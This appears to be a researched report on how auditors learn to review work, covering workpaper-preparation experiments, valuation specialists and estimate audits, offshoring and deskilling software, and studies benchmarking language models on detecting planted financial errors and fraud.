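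The reviewers may also have been at a disadvantage because they practised on workpapers that contained no errors, which may have taught them to expect correct work. If so, the comparison was partly between preparing workpapers and a poor kind of review practice. A trainee who reviewed flawed workpapers and was told what she had missed might do as well as one who had prepared workpapers, or better.

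The questions that all the students answered after the first task may explain the lack of any gain on conceptual errors. Two of the questions were about types and categories of investment, and two of the three conceptual errors were investments in the wrong category. The questions gave both groups the same short lesson on the point, which could have hidden a difference between them. With only three conceptual errors to find, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

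Ten of the 68 students who answered a question about which task they had done first got it wrong, which is another sign that the two kinds of practice may not have been very different. Carrasco excluded one of the ten for another reason, and the results were similar without the other nine. Still, the errors suggest that a single short session made little impression on some students, whereas new auditors traditionally spent a year or more preparing tests before they reviewed any.

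Partners believe such practice matters. In a 2015 study by Westermann, Bedard and Earley, cited by Carrasco, they consistently attributed their own technical knowledge to learning on the job. But these partners had all learned in much the same way, so they could not know how they would have developed with different training. The experiment neither confirms their belief nor gives much reason to reject it. A better test would randomly assign some new auditors to do more preparing over their first year and others to do less and review flawed workpapers instead, then compare how well the two groups review afterwards.

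### When the separate tests are sound

A reviewer can also face workpapers in which every test is correct but the overall conclusion is wrong. At the garden-tool wholesaler, for example, one workpaper might show that a sample of December's invoices matched the shipping papers. Another might record that several customers denied owing money, and a third that unusually many goods came back in January. If the team concludes in its summary that receivables are fairly stated, it has failed to consider its evidence as a whole.

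*Improving Auditors' Review of Inconsistent Audit Evidence*, by Jacqueline Hammersley, Leiby and Nielsen, addresses this problem. Hammersley's CV lists the paper as forthcoming in *Accounting Horizons* in 2026 (Hammersley 2025). In two experiments, which they presented at a conference in 2021, the researchers encouraged some reviewers to adopt a "promotion focus", a frame of mind that broadens attention and favours the big picture. Its opposite, a "prevention focus", narrows attention and stresses avoiding mistakes.

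Reviewers with a promotion focus noticed more of the inconsistencies between pieces of evidence, made more use of them when judging whether the evidence as a whole was sufficient, and were more likely to report them to the manager. When a reviewer reports an inconsistency, the team has to do more work or propose a correction to the accounts.

These reviewers did better without extra practice at preparing the tests. So reviewers sometimes miss a problem they already know enough to recognise, and changing how they approach the file can be enough to help them find it. Preparing single tests may even be poor practice for this kind of review, because someone preparing one workpaper need not compare it with the others.

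A reviewer who takes a broader view might miss more of Carrasco's mechanical errors, such as a missing signature or a reversed entry. A reviewer who is narrowly trying to avoid mistakes seems better suited to catching them. If a promotion focus makes reviewers less careful about such details, a firm might do better to encourage it in managers and leave staff to check the details. But the experiment on specialised review suggests that a sensible division of labour can make reviewers less accurate.

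### Auditors who have worked on the other side

All the evidence so far compares preparing audit work with reviewing it. None of Carrasco's students kept Halcyon Boards' accounts, and the preparers only tested entries that the company was supposed to have made. There is very little direct research on whether auditors judge accounts better if they have produced accounts themselves.

In the most relevant study, *You Can't Get There From Here* (2022), Lisic, Pittman and colleagues examined audit partners who had worked outside public accounting, the part of the profession that provides audits and other services to clients. They interviewed 20 partners with such experience and nine without it, then compared audits by the two kinds of partner using hand-collected data. Partners with outside experience tended to deliver higher-quality audits and to work more efficiently.

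Among "boomerang" auditors, who had left public accounting and later returned, first-hand experience of a major oversight position mattered most for audit quality. Efficiency was higher when partners had held such a position or had worked in the specialised industry they now audited.

This gives some support to the idea that auditors benefit from having worked on the client side, but it is weak evidence about bookkeeping. Someone in an oversight position spends much of her time checking other people's work, so the job may be more like reviewing than recording transactions. She also learns how the business makes money and what pressures its managers face. Any of these could make her a better auditor, even if she has never done any bookkeeping.

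The boomerangs had been auditors before they left for industry, so we can learn little from their results about someone who keeps accounts first and learns to audit later. Firms probably invite back the people they remember as good, and those who won senior jobs in industry may have been unusually able anyway. A well-run company may also prefer a partner who has worked in a similar business, as with the industry specialists in the field studies.

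An experiment could remove most of these problems. Researchers could have some trainees keep the books of a simulated company for several weeks while others spent the same time studying audit cases. Both groups would then look for misstatements planted in another company's accounts. If keeping books helps, the benefit should be largest for misstatements that an auditor finds by tracing how entries flow through the accounts, such as omitted purchases, and smaller for those that an auditor needs industry knowledge to find.

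Daoust and Malsch, in *When the client is a former auditor*, studied 36 people who had moved in the opposite direction, from auditing to company accounting, and were now clients of auditors. These former auditors used their knowledge of auditing to help the audit proceed and also to influence it, for instance by filtering the information that auditors received, coaching them and monitoring their work.

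An auditor who has worked in a company's finance department might recognise this kind of steering because she has seen or done it. But reviewers in the field study were not very aware that preparers tailored work for them, even though they tailored their own work for the next reviewer. The auditor may need someone to point out the steering before her experience helps.

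## Auditing estimates that auditors could not produce themselves

An auditor who has kept a company's books can trace an invoice into the ledger, but some of the largest figures in the accounts are estimates with no invoice behind them. Examples in the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a guide by the regulator's staff, include allowances for credit losses, contingent liabilities (debts that may or may not fall due) and the value of assets. These figures depend on assumptions about the future, so management can bias them without forging documents.

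Many estimates are fair values, the prices assets would fetch in an orderly sale. Anyone can look up the price of a listed share, but valuing a private business usually requires a model. Testing goodwill often requires one too. Goodwill arises when a company buys a business for more than the fair value of its separate assets less its debts. The buyer must later test whether the business is still worth its book value, the amount recorded in the accounts. If it isn't, the buyer records an impairment, a write-down that reduces profit.

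### One point on the discount rate

Suppose that a retailer's auditor has set materiality at $500,000. The retailer owns a chain of garden centres with a book value of $14.5 million, including goodwill. Management expects the chain to generate cash of $1.00, $1.05, $1.10, $1.15 and $1.20 million over the next five years, and then 2 per cent more each year for ever. A discounted cash flow model converts these amounts into a value today:

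value = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *C*₅/(1 + *r*)⁵ + [*C*₅(1 + *g*)/(*r* − *g*)]/(1 + *r*)⁵

Here *C*₁ to *C*₅ are the five yearly amounts, *g* is the later growth rate, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors would demand for the risk. The results, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Discount rate | Cash from years 1 to 5 | Cash from later years | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
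| 9% | 4.25 | 11.36 | 15.61 |
| 10% | 4.13 | 9.50 | 13.63 |

At 9 per cent the chain is worth $1.1 million more than its book value, so the retailer records nothing, but at 10 per cent it is worth about $0.9 million less and the retailer must write it down. This one-point change moves the value by almost four times the materiality threshold, and even a quarter of a point would move it by about $545,000.

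The auditor can recalculate all of this and compare the first forecast with last year's cash. But at a discount rate of 9 per cent, nearly three-quarters of the value comes from cash after the fifth year, and no document can prove that 9 per cent is the right rate. She has to know how investors price risk to judge the rate, and she would not learn that from bookkeeping or ordinary audit work.

US rules allow the auditor to test the company's own process, develop an independent estimate, or look at later events, such as a sale of the chain after year-end. For a fully independent estimate, she would have to produce a valuation herself.

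### Checking the model piece by piece

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit such estimates and what goes wrong. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test the details of management's estimate, verifying its elements one at a time. They relied too heavily on management's process and did not critically analyse the estimate as a whole. The problems they described included failing to notice that an estimate conflicted with other data inside the company or with conditions outside it.

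Emily Griffith gives an example of such a conflict in her doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (2014). A company forecasts higher revenue because it plans to open stores, and lower expenses because it plans to cut sales staff. Each forecast matches a real plan, so an auditor who checks them separately will accept both, even though the new stores will need staff.

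Griffith and colleagues traced the problems to auditing standards and firm policies that emphasised verifying management's model, and to firms' division of the necessary knowledge between auditors and valuation specialists. Firms had extended procedures that work for accounts with little uncertainty to estimates, where they probably work less well. The way regulators inspected audits reinforced this habit, and firms were reluctant to change without a clearly better method. The researchers thought these conventions defeated auditors' good-faith attempts to be sceptical.

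Interviews with 24 people can't establish how common the problem is, but these auditors had little reason to make their own methods sound worse than they were.

### Who does what when a specialist joins

Firms have responded to the gap in knowledge largely by employing specialists. According to *What Are the Determinants and Consequences of Auditor's Use of In-House Specialists?*, the global networks used specialists in 50 per cent of their PCAOB-inspected audits in 2006 and 90 per cent in 2018.

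For her dissertation, Griffith interviewed 28 auditors who had worked extensively with valuation specialists. She counted how often they assigned each task to the specialist or to the audit team:

| Task | Mentions | Specialist (%) | Audit team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the discount rate and related inputs | 44 | 98 | 2 |
| Evaluating the valuation method | 54 | 93 | 2 |
| Evaluating the client's financial projections | 49 | 33 | 65 |
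| Deciding whether the statements are materially misstated | 10 | 0 | 90 |

So specialists do much of the work auditors could not do, and auditors draw the overall conclusion. This split makes some sense because the audit team knows the client's plans and the specialist knows the market. But it leaves auditors reviewing work they could not have prepared. Ten of the 28 said they relied on specialists' work without reviewing it extensively, in some cases because the team lacked the expertise.

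*Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* (Griffith and Hammersley 2019), a draft of an article published in 2023, combined these interviews with interviews of 14 specialists. Twenty-seven of the auditors filtered the information that passed between the client and the specialist, and 24 edited the specialist's memo. Some edits were harmless, such as adding a reference to a test the audit team had done. But one auditor described deleting part of a specialist's work on the cost of capital because it did not fit what the team was saying about the business. Thirteen of the 14 specialists left the final decision on disagreements to the auditors.

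An auditor who edits a memo to match her file removes the evidence that might have changed her mind, and the next reviewer will see no sign that anyone disagreed.

The PCAOB (2018) amended its rules on specialists to increase attention to the areas where auditors use them. Auditors must now agree on responsibilities with the specialist and look for limitations in the specialist's report. Griffith and Hammersley expected little to change, because the new rules did not require auditors to learn any valuation, did not make specialists more responsible for the outcome, and could not make fair values less uncertain. They also thought that the duty to resolve inconsistencies might make auditors feel more justified in editing memos. These predictions come from interviews held in 2012 and 2015, so they still need testing against audits done under the new rules.

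### A warning that some auditors ignored

Eighteen of the 28 auditors mentioned caveats, which are reservations or follow-up items that specialists include in their memos. Some auditors found them helpful, while others thought specialists wrote them to limit their own responsibility.

Griffith tested the effect of a caveat on 78 senior auditors from three of the four largest firms. They averaged 3.7 years' experience but had worked on only 1.8 audits involving a discounted cash flow. Each reviewed a file on a fictional electronics company whose estimated fair value was $670 million, or $80 million above book value. All five main assumptions fell within ranges that the audit team or the specialist had called reasonable, but every one except capital expenditure lay towards the end that raised the value. The file also gave the effect of replacing each assumption with a less aggressive one:

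| Assumption | Reduction in value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 39.1 |
| Operating expenses | 36.4 |
| Capital expenditure | 8.9 |
| Discount rate | 10.7 |
| Long-term growth | 6.7 |

No single change uses up the $80 million. The changes to revenue and operating expenses together take off $75.5 million, and the change to the discount rate brings the total to $86.2 million, so the company fails the test. An auditor who thought to add these three numbers, which are already in the file, could find the problem.

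Some auditors received a memo in which the specialist noted that the discount rate and the growth rate were both at the aggressive end. The others received the same memo without that caveat. All of them then rated the expertise and objectivity of whoever had prepared the client's estimate, and Griffith split them at the median by how credible they found the preparer.

| Preparer's credibility | Caveat | Recommended an adjustment | Estimate likely to be fair (0–10) | Management bias (0–10) |
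|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | No | 39% | 5.53 | 5.91 |
| Lower | Yes | 55% | 4.55 | 6.09 |
| Higher | No | 22% | 6.12 | 5.71 |
| Higher | Yes | 13% | 7.00 | 5.62 |

The caveat seemed to help only auditors who already had doubts about the preparer. These auditors also drew more inferences of their own from the evidence than any other group. The effect on their recommendations is less certain. Among auditors with doubts, chance alone would produce a gap in the predicted direction as large as the one between 39 and 55 per cent about 16 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for the fairness ratings is 5 per cent.

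Griffith did not assign credibility at random, and she measured it after the auditors had judged the estimate. Some auditors may therefore have rated the preparer as less credible because they already disliked the estimate. The caveat did not reliably lower the average credibility rating, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out for individual auditors. In two later experiments, reported in *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations* (Griffith 2018), a similar cue helped only when something about the situation, such as risk, gave auditors more motivation to use it.

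### What inspectors find

The PCAOB's staff still find auditors checking parts of an estimate without evaluating it. Their 2025 guide lists common deficiencies at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors traced significant assumptions to a source without asking whether the assumptions were reasonable. Others only questioned the client or repeated the calculation, or never identified which assumptions were significant. In the garden-centre example, an auditor might confirm that the 2 per cent growth rate came from an industry report but never ask whether this chain could grow that fast.

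Inspection results for audits as a whole have improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes the change between the 2024 and 2025 inspections as remarkable. These results show the share of a firm's inspected audits with serious deficiencies of any kind, so they may have improved without any change in how auditors handle estimates.

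A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is less reassuring for estimates than for other figures, because if the retailer chose 9 per cent when 10 would have been better, nobody may be able to prove it, and the company will have nothing to restate.

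The same difficulty affects research on whether specialists improve audits. In *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, Barr-Pulliam, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) found that inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits that used specialists, but found no association between specialist use and restatements. Firms call in specialists for large clients with complex estimates, so the extra deficiencies may only reflect harder audits.

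### Lack of knowledge or lack of challenge

Inspectors' findings cannot show why auditors check estimates more than they challenge them. An auditor who only recalculates a model may not know enough to question it, or may be following an audit programme that requires nothing more.

There is good evidence that auditors lack valuation knowledge. Specialists interviewed by Griffith and Hammersley mostly blamed this lack when they and auditors failed to understand each other. Griffith and Hammersley also cite Kjellevold (2019), who found that auditors in Norway, and even their specialists, often struggled to understand valuations prepared by clients' experts. Cannon and Bedard (2017), whom they also cite, found that auditors were more likely to propose adjusting an estimate when they had used a specialist. We would expect this if auditors' lack of knowledge were the obstacle, though specialists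 also tend to work on the riskier estimates.

The best evidence for the other explanation comes from experiments that changed auditors' judgments without teaching them valuation. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, put auditors into a "deliberative mindset" meant to make them think more broadly and draw on more sources. This made them better at identifying unreasonable estimates. If lack of knowledge were the only problem, changing their mindset should not have helped.

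The caveat experiment supports the same conclusion. All four groups gave similar ratings for management's bias, so those who accepted the estimate had noticed about as much bias as those who wanted to change it. They also did not need to build a model, because the calculations were already in the file.

Relations with the client may also matter, as they do when auditors suspect fraud. After allowing for credibility, Griffith found that 43 per cent of auditors recommended an adjustment when an outside firm had prepared the estimate, but only 22 per cent when the client's staff had. The auditors did not consider the outside firm's estimate less reasonable. Griffith suggests that auditors may find it easier to challenge a client when they can blame a third party. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time, so the result needs repeating.

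Regulators have not settled on a remedy. PCAOB staff cite as good practice that some firms required a standard audit programme for estimates and more review by partners. In the UK, the FRC's *Challenge of Management Letter* warns that more processes and templates can stifle critical thinking and leave less time for it. In Griffith's case, a programme that required auditors to change several assumptions at once would probably have helped, but one that added a signature for each assumption probably would not.

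These experiments suggest that auditors already know enough to catch more of the biased estimates, at least when the bias forms a pattern across assumptions. They don't show that an auditor can tell whether a 9 per cent discount rate should have been 10 per cent. Training helped Earley's novices judge such rates better, but most firms leave that judgment to a specialist, and the auditor may edit the specialist's answer.

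## What happens when service centres, software and AI take over junior audit work

Service centres, audit software and AI increasingly carry out the routine tests that new staff used to learn from. Some partners worry that auditors who never do these tests themselves will be bad at reviewing them a few years later.

### Learning from routine tests

Westermann, Bedard and Earley (2015), in *Learning the "Craft" of Auditing*, interviewed 30 partners, some fairly new and others with long experience, at one of the Big Four, the largest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The interviews confirmed that auditors gain technical knowledge mainly on the job, from the people they work with on each audit.

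Testing the cash balance is a traditional task for new staff. Suppose that the garden-tool wholesaler's books show $180,000 in the bank on 31 December, but the bank's letter to the auditor gives a balance of $212,000. The company explains the difference with a list. Suppliers had not yet cashed cheques for $40,000, and a deposit of $8,000 had not yet reached the account:

212,000 − 40,000 + 8,000 = 180,000

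The trainee looks for each item in January's bank statement. If the $8,000 arrived on 2 January, the explanation is probably true. If it arrived on 20 January, the company may have recorded January's receipts in December. The arithmetic is easy, but if a senior explains why the date matters, the trainee learns something about cutoff and why auditors trust a bank's records more than a client's list.

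The partners had come through the apprenticeship successfully, but by 2015 they already thought it was becoming less effective. They attributed this to the character of new recruits, the way firms taught them at induction, economic and regulatory pressure, and supervisors' reluctance to give candid feedback. They also thought that information technology distracted people and reduced personal contact.

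Partners at other firms agree that auditors learn by watching each other. Staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, interviewed 15 audit leaders and 141 partners in charge of audits at six large firms for *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024). Most said people learn scepticism best by observing it on audits, and that remote work during and after the pandemic may have harmed it. About 98 per cent also said their own firm's culture promotes scepticism, so these interviews are better evidence of what partners believe than of how sceptical their staff are.

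### Sending the tests elsewhere

Firms began moving routine tests away from new staff well before the current wave of AI. According to Compliance Week, the accounting professor Brian Daugherty heard KPMG describe a pilot programme in 2007 that sent low-risk, repetitive tasks to offshore offices. He and Denise Dickins then interviewed partners and found that all the Big Four firms had such programmes.

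The offices that do this work are now called shared service centres. They may be in the audit firm's own country or abroad, and their staff usually work remotely as junior or senior team members. A typical task is checking the arithmetic in a schedule the client prepared.

*Firms Tell the PCAOB There's an Offshoring Brain Drain*, an article on the accounting news site Going Concern, reproduces what the regulator's 2024 report said about these centres. One firm wanted its US teams to give its centre about 20 per cent of all audit hours. At another, use of the centres grew by about 28 per cent in 2023, to roughly 84,000 hours, or 6 per cent of the firm's hours on audits of listed companies and brokers. Most of the work involved little risk or judgment, but the centres were doing more tests of controls. Going Concern had heard of much higher shares at many firms but gives no data.

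A target of sending 20 per cent of audit hours to a service centre could remove much of a trainee's usual work. If junior auditors do half the hours on an audit, and all the hours sent to the centre would otherwise have been theirs, the centre takes 40 per cent of their work. They might spend the freed time on harder tests, which could teach them more, or the firm might hire fewer of them.

Some of the partners interviewed feared that new staff would miss basic skills and later have trouble reviewing those areas. One said, "Our staff now will never see cash testing, as it is done offshore." Respondents from three firms also saw benefits for audit quality, because service centres do standard work consistently. Respondents linked some of the pressure to use the centres to profit margins.

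These are predictions. The median manager in Bonner, Libby and Nelson's study had five years' experience, so someone who joined a firm in 2024 might become a manager around 2029. Nobody interviewed in 2024 could have seen how well that person would review cash testing as a manager. Carrasco's experiment on preparing work before reviewing it only weakly supports the fear.

A study of "boundary spanners", the people who coordinate audit teams in different countries, found that offshoring affected auditors' learning, according to a summary by the American Accounting Association. It also found that these coordinators sometimes deepened the divisions between the teams they were supposed to bring together. The change in learning is not necessarily bad, and staff at the service centres are learning too, but they may never become the managers who review the tests.

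Firms could teach cash testing in other ways if they knew what their auditors needed to learn from it. But PCAOB inspectors found that some firms had not documented the competencies they expected of staff at each level. Such a firm will have trouble working out which skills its staff lose when it sends a test elsewhere.

### When the software makes the decision

A trainee who still does her own audit tests may learn little if software makes the decisions. The theory of technology dominance, which Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed in 1998, predicts this. *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) explains that deskilling can happen when experienced people lose skills they no longer use or when new people never develop them.

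An auditor might answer questions about a client's business in software that then lists the risks and the tests to carry out. She would reach a sensible plan without having to decide which facts matter, so she would need the software again next year. The more serious problem is that she may not know enough to notice when the software is wrong.

Arnold and colleagues describe three earlier tests of this prediction. McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) gave some novices a knowledge management system for a learning task and had others work manually. The novices with the system did better while they had it and significantly worse once the researchers took it away.

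Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) asked auditors from several firms, who had about six years' experience on average, to identify a client's business risks without their usual software. Auditors from firms with restrictive software, which gives strong guidance and leaves users little choice, did much worse than auditors from firms with less restrictive software.

Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared auditors from two firms, one of which had much more formal procedures. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones.

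The two comparisons between firms involve realistic amounts of exposure to the software, but neither assigned auditors to firms at random. A firm may choose restrictive software because its auditors need more guidance, or people who dislike making judgments may prefer to work at a firm that uses it. The equal scores on simple tasks are some evidence that the auditors did not already differ in ability. But simple tasks can fail to reveal such a difference, much as the early payroll study may have failed to reveal the benefits of experience.

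Testing auditors without the software is also unusual, since they normally have it, just as accountants normally have calculators. But the comparison matters for anyone who has to check the software's answer, because they need a way to reach a judgment without relying on it.

A form seemed to help managers at one of the firms Bonner studied, which suggests that structured guidance does not always prevent learning. Auditors may learn more from a form that explains why a factor matters than from a program that supplies only the answer.

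### Software redesigned to teach

Arnold and colleagues tested whether better-designed software could teach its users. They worked with insolvency staff in Australia, who take over failing companies and decide whether to continue the business, sell it or close it. The 67 participants who completed the training were on average 25 years old, with 21 months of insolvency experience. They practised decisions that people in their field normally don't make until they have at least five years' experience.

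The training lasted three days and used re-enacted versions of real cases, with documents, financial statements and filmed interviews. Participants in every group recommended what to do, consulted a program called INSOLVE, revised their recommendation and explained their reasons (self-explanation). They then learned what the manager in charge had decided and why (explanatory feedback).

The researchers made four versions of the program by varying two features. The first was the layout of 25 facts relevant to a company's survival. Some participants saw them in alphabetical order, and others saw them in a map that showed how 14 experts connected them. The second was how the program gave explanations. Some participants had to ask for them, while others received them automatically, starting with definitions, then rules, then strategy.

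Before and after the training, participants arranged the 25 facts on a screen by how closely related they thought the facts were. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for similarity to the experts' map, and treated a score above 0.3 as strong agreement.

| Layout | Explanations | Participants | Final score | Change over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 12 | 0.197 | −0.015 |
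| Alphabetical | Automatic | 20 | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Experts' map | On request | 13 | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Experts' map | Automatic | 22 | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The group with neither feature ended up slightly less like the experts than it began. The experts' map seemed to help. After adjusting for participants' initial scores, a difference this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time. For automatic explanations the figure is 10 per cent, which is weak evidence of an effect, although the paper's abstract calls both effects significant. The group with both features had almost the same final scores as the group with only the map.

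The map may have had an effect simply because participants who had looked at the experts' arrangement for much of the training remembered where things went, without understanding why. At the end, participants also worked through two cases again without the program. This could have shown whether they made better decisions, but the paper's analysis covers only the arrangements.

The groups may have differed in other ways too. Everyone in a training session used the same version of the program, and firms sent people to whichever session suited them, so an unusually good group of trainees or one lively session could have affected the comparison. Because no group did the full training without INSOLVE, the experiment cannot show whether the program hindered anyone.

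Still, the result weakens the argument that software must deskill its users. If the order of facts on a screen can affect what people learn, firms have some control over the problem. They also have a reason to neglect it, because software that saves time this year pays for itself sooner than software that helps produce better managers in five years.

### AI and hiring in 2026

INSOLVE followed rules that its designers had taken from experts. The AI that firms are now adopting can also read contracts, write up tests and draft conclusions, so it could replace more of a trainee's work.

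All six firms in the PCAOB's 2024 interviews reported investing in AI. CAQ's *How Auditor Expertise Strengthens U.S. Capital Markets* (2026) claims that AI is speeding up manual tasks and that firms are building it into their audit work while teaching critical thinking. It quotes a PwC leader who praises the firm's "apprenticeship culture", in which people learn by watching experienced auditors. The CAQ represents audit firms, so it has an interest in presenting the change favourably. Its article gives no data on how much junior work AI now does or whether auditors are becoming more skilled.

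Information about hiring is firmer, though most of it comes from one firm, PwC. Mousicos (2025), in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*, reported that PwC would hire fewer graduates in the UK. In August 2026 the head of PwC in the US said that it was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Two months later, the firm's UK chief executive predicted that hiring of young people in professional services would "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*).

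These announcements cover consulting as well as audit, and a firm can cut graduate jobs because business is slow or because it is sending work abroad. Executives may also prefer to cite AI, which sounds better than weak demand. So it is hard to say how many trainee auditors AI has replaced.

Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* that firms are reconsidering what they teach the graduates they do hire. At the companies they audit, AI is also replacing the entry-level work that trained generations of finance chiefs, according to Birchall (2026) in *Companies risk a CFO talent crisis by automating junior finance roles*. If that continues, fewer people on either side of an audit will have prepared accounts or audit tests by hand.

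The best-known attempt to measure the effects of AI on audits concerns an earlier generation of the technology. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, used more than 310,000 CVs to find out how many AI specialists worked at the 36 largest audit firms. They then compared firms' recent investment in these specialists with later results. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much firms differ) went with these changes:

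| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of a restatement | 5.0% lower |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower |
| Number of accounting employees after three years | 3.6% lower |
| Number of accounting employees after four years | 7.1% lower |

This is encouraging for audit quality, but firms that hire AI specialists may also be improving in other ways, and restatements include only the errors that someone found.

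Staff numbers fell several years after the investment in AI, and any loss of skill among reviewers would take longer to appear, because the people reviewing work in those years had mostly learned by doing the tests themselves. A firm could therefore benefit from AI for some time while relying on skills it had stopped teaching. The study does not show whether this happened, because its results would look much the same either way.

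### Finding errors in financial statements

A loss of human skill matters less if AI can find misstatements by itself. Computer scientists have begun to test large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on planted errors much like those in the experiments on auditors. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026. The test designs are still worth examining, because even a perfect score on some of the tests would reveal little about audit skill.

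In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 371 income statements, balance sheets and cash flow statements from large American companies. Real transaction records are confidential, so they had GPT-4 invent transactions that added up to the published figures. They then had it insert errors in the statements by deleting a line, adding a line, changing a number or moving an item to the wrong category.

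The researchers gave the transactions and the statements to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and scored several steps separately. For each kind of test, they used a random sample of 150 statements.

| Step completed correctly | GPT-3.5-turbo, one error (%) | GPT-4, one error (%) | GPT-4, several errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the statement was wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Identified the type of error | 76 | 90 | 75 |
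| Located the line | 42 | 74 | 59 |
| Cited the relevant accounting standard | 14 | 26 | 19 |
| Had the standard among its top five | 36 | 52 | 40 |
| Completed every step, including the correction | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Both models also recognised every correct statement as correct. So they could tell that something was wrong much more reliably than they could say where it was or which standard it broke. (The paper's text puts GPT-4's accuracy on error types at only about 50 per cent, which does not match its own table.)

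The perfect scores are less impressive than they appear, because the transactions were always right and only the statement was wrong, so a model could find the error by comparing the two. In most of this report's examples, however, the books contain the same misstatement as the accounts. If the garden-tool wholesaler records January's sales in December, its records will add up to the published total, and a model that only compares the two will find nothing wrong.

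The invented transactions also contain odd bookkeeping. In an example that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, Meta's year-end cash of $41.9 billion equals the year's receipts minus its payments, leaving out the $14.7 billion Meta held at the start of the year. Someone who had kept a set of books would probably have noticed the omission. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their transactions were simplified and not fully realistic.

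The evidence on explanations is weaker than the evidence on citations. The researchers scored each explanation by how closely its meaning resembled a reference answer. GPT-4 scored 0.878 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.869, although GPT-3.5-turbo had located the wrong line more than half the time. Because the scores are so close, they are little help in judging which model understood the error.

Factors other than the models' ability may also have contributed to the low citation scores. GPT-4 planted the errors and supplied the "correct" standard for each, so parts of the answer key may have been wrong. A separate search program retrieved the standards, and its mistakes would also have lowered the scores.

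The final row of the table combines all these difficulties with a very strict test of the correction. Even if the steps were independent, GPT-4 would identify the type, locate the line and cite the standard in only about 17 per cent of single-error cases:

0.90 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.17

Its corrected statement then had to match the original almost word for word, so a human auditor could fail the test by laying out the statement differently.

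### Finding errors in other documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a task closer to reading a file for mistakes. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, including research reports, contracts and tender announcements. The researchers published separate results for a small set in English. They used GPT-4o to insert 4,123 errors, which five financial experts checked.

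Some of the errors, such as a date of 31 April, take only general knowledge to spot. Others, such as calling a loan equity, take financial knowledge. The hardest require connecting information from different parts of the document, such as when the text gives a growth rate of 10.9 per cent and a later table gives 5.7 per cent.

The researchers measured recall, the share of planted errors that a model found, and precision, the share of its reports that were correct. They combined the two in a score called F1:

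F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the models on the main set, at 48 per cent, followed by Qwen3-14B at 43 per cent. Two second-year finance students, who read a sample of 100 documents, averaged 64 per cent. The students and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistake:

| Errors requiring | GPT-4o: recall (%) | GPT-4o: precision (%) | Students: recall (%) | Students: precision (%) |
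|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79 | 39 | 61 | 83 |
| Financial knowledge | 52 | 43 | 45 | 85 |
| Reasoning | 57 | 28 | 44 | 85 |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than the students did in every category, but most of its reports were wrong. For reasoning errors, a reviewer would have had to check about seven reports to find two correct ones. Whether the reports are useful depends on how quickly she can dismiss the wrong ones, which depends on what she knows.

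Some of those reports were only partly wrong. A model got credit only if it also named the right type of error, so when GPT-4o noticed a wrong unit of measurement but called it a formatting error, the researchers counted that as a failure. But GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because it had written the errors and helped select them. GPT-5 did best on the English set, with recall of 50 per cent and precision of 57 per cent, but that set had only 56 documents.

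The models did much worse on long documents. The best F1 for any model was 58 per cent on stock research reports, which are short, and 10 per cent on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. This would matter in an audit, where contradictory facts may be hundreds of pages apart.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on other documents with planted errors, together with another model's reasoning about them, and its F1 rose from 43 to 54 per cent. GPT-4o planted the errors in both the training and test documents, so part of the gain may come from learning how it tends to plant them. The researchers left out balance sheets and income statements because checking those often requires the underlying data.

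### Finding fraud

Planted errors lack the concealment that makes fraud hard to detect. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore used real cases in which the SEC had taken action over false or misleading accounts. The cases cover 84 companies. The study tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, on three tasks.

| Task | What the model received | Cases | GPT-5.5 accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
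|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge management's explanation of a change in profit | The explanation, with original and corrected figures | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge whether a passage is misleading | The passage | 294 | 4 | 25 |
| Classify the type of fraud | A description of the misconduct | 295 | 52 | 52 |

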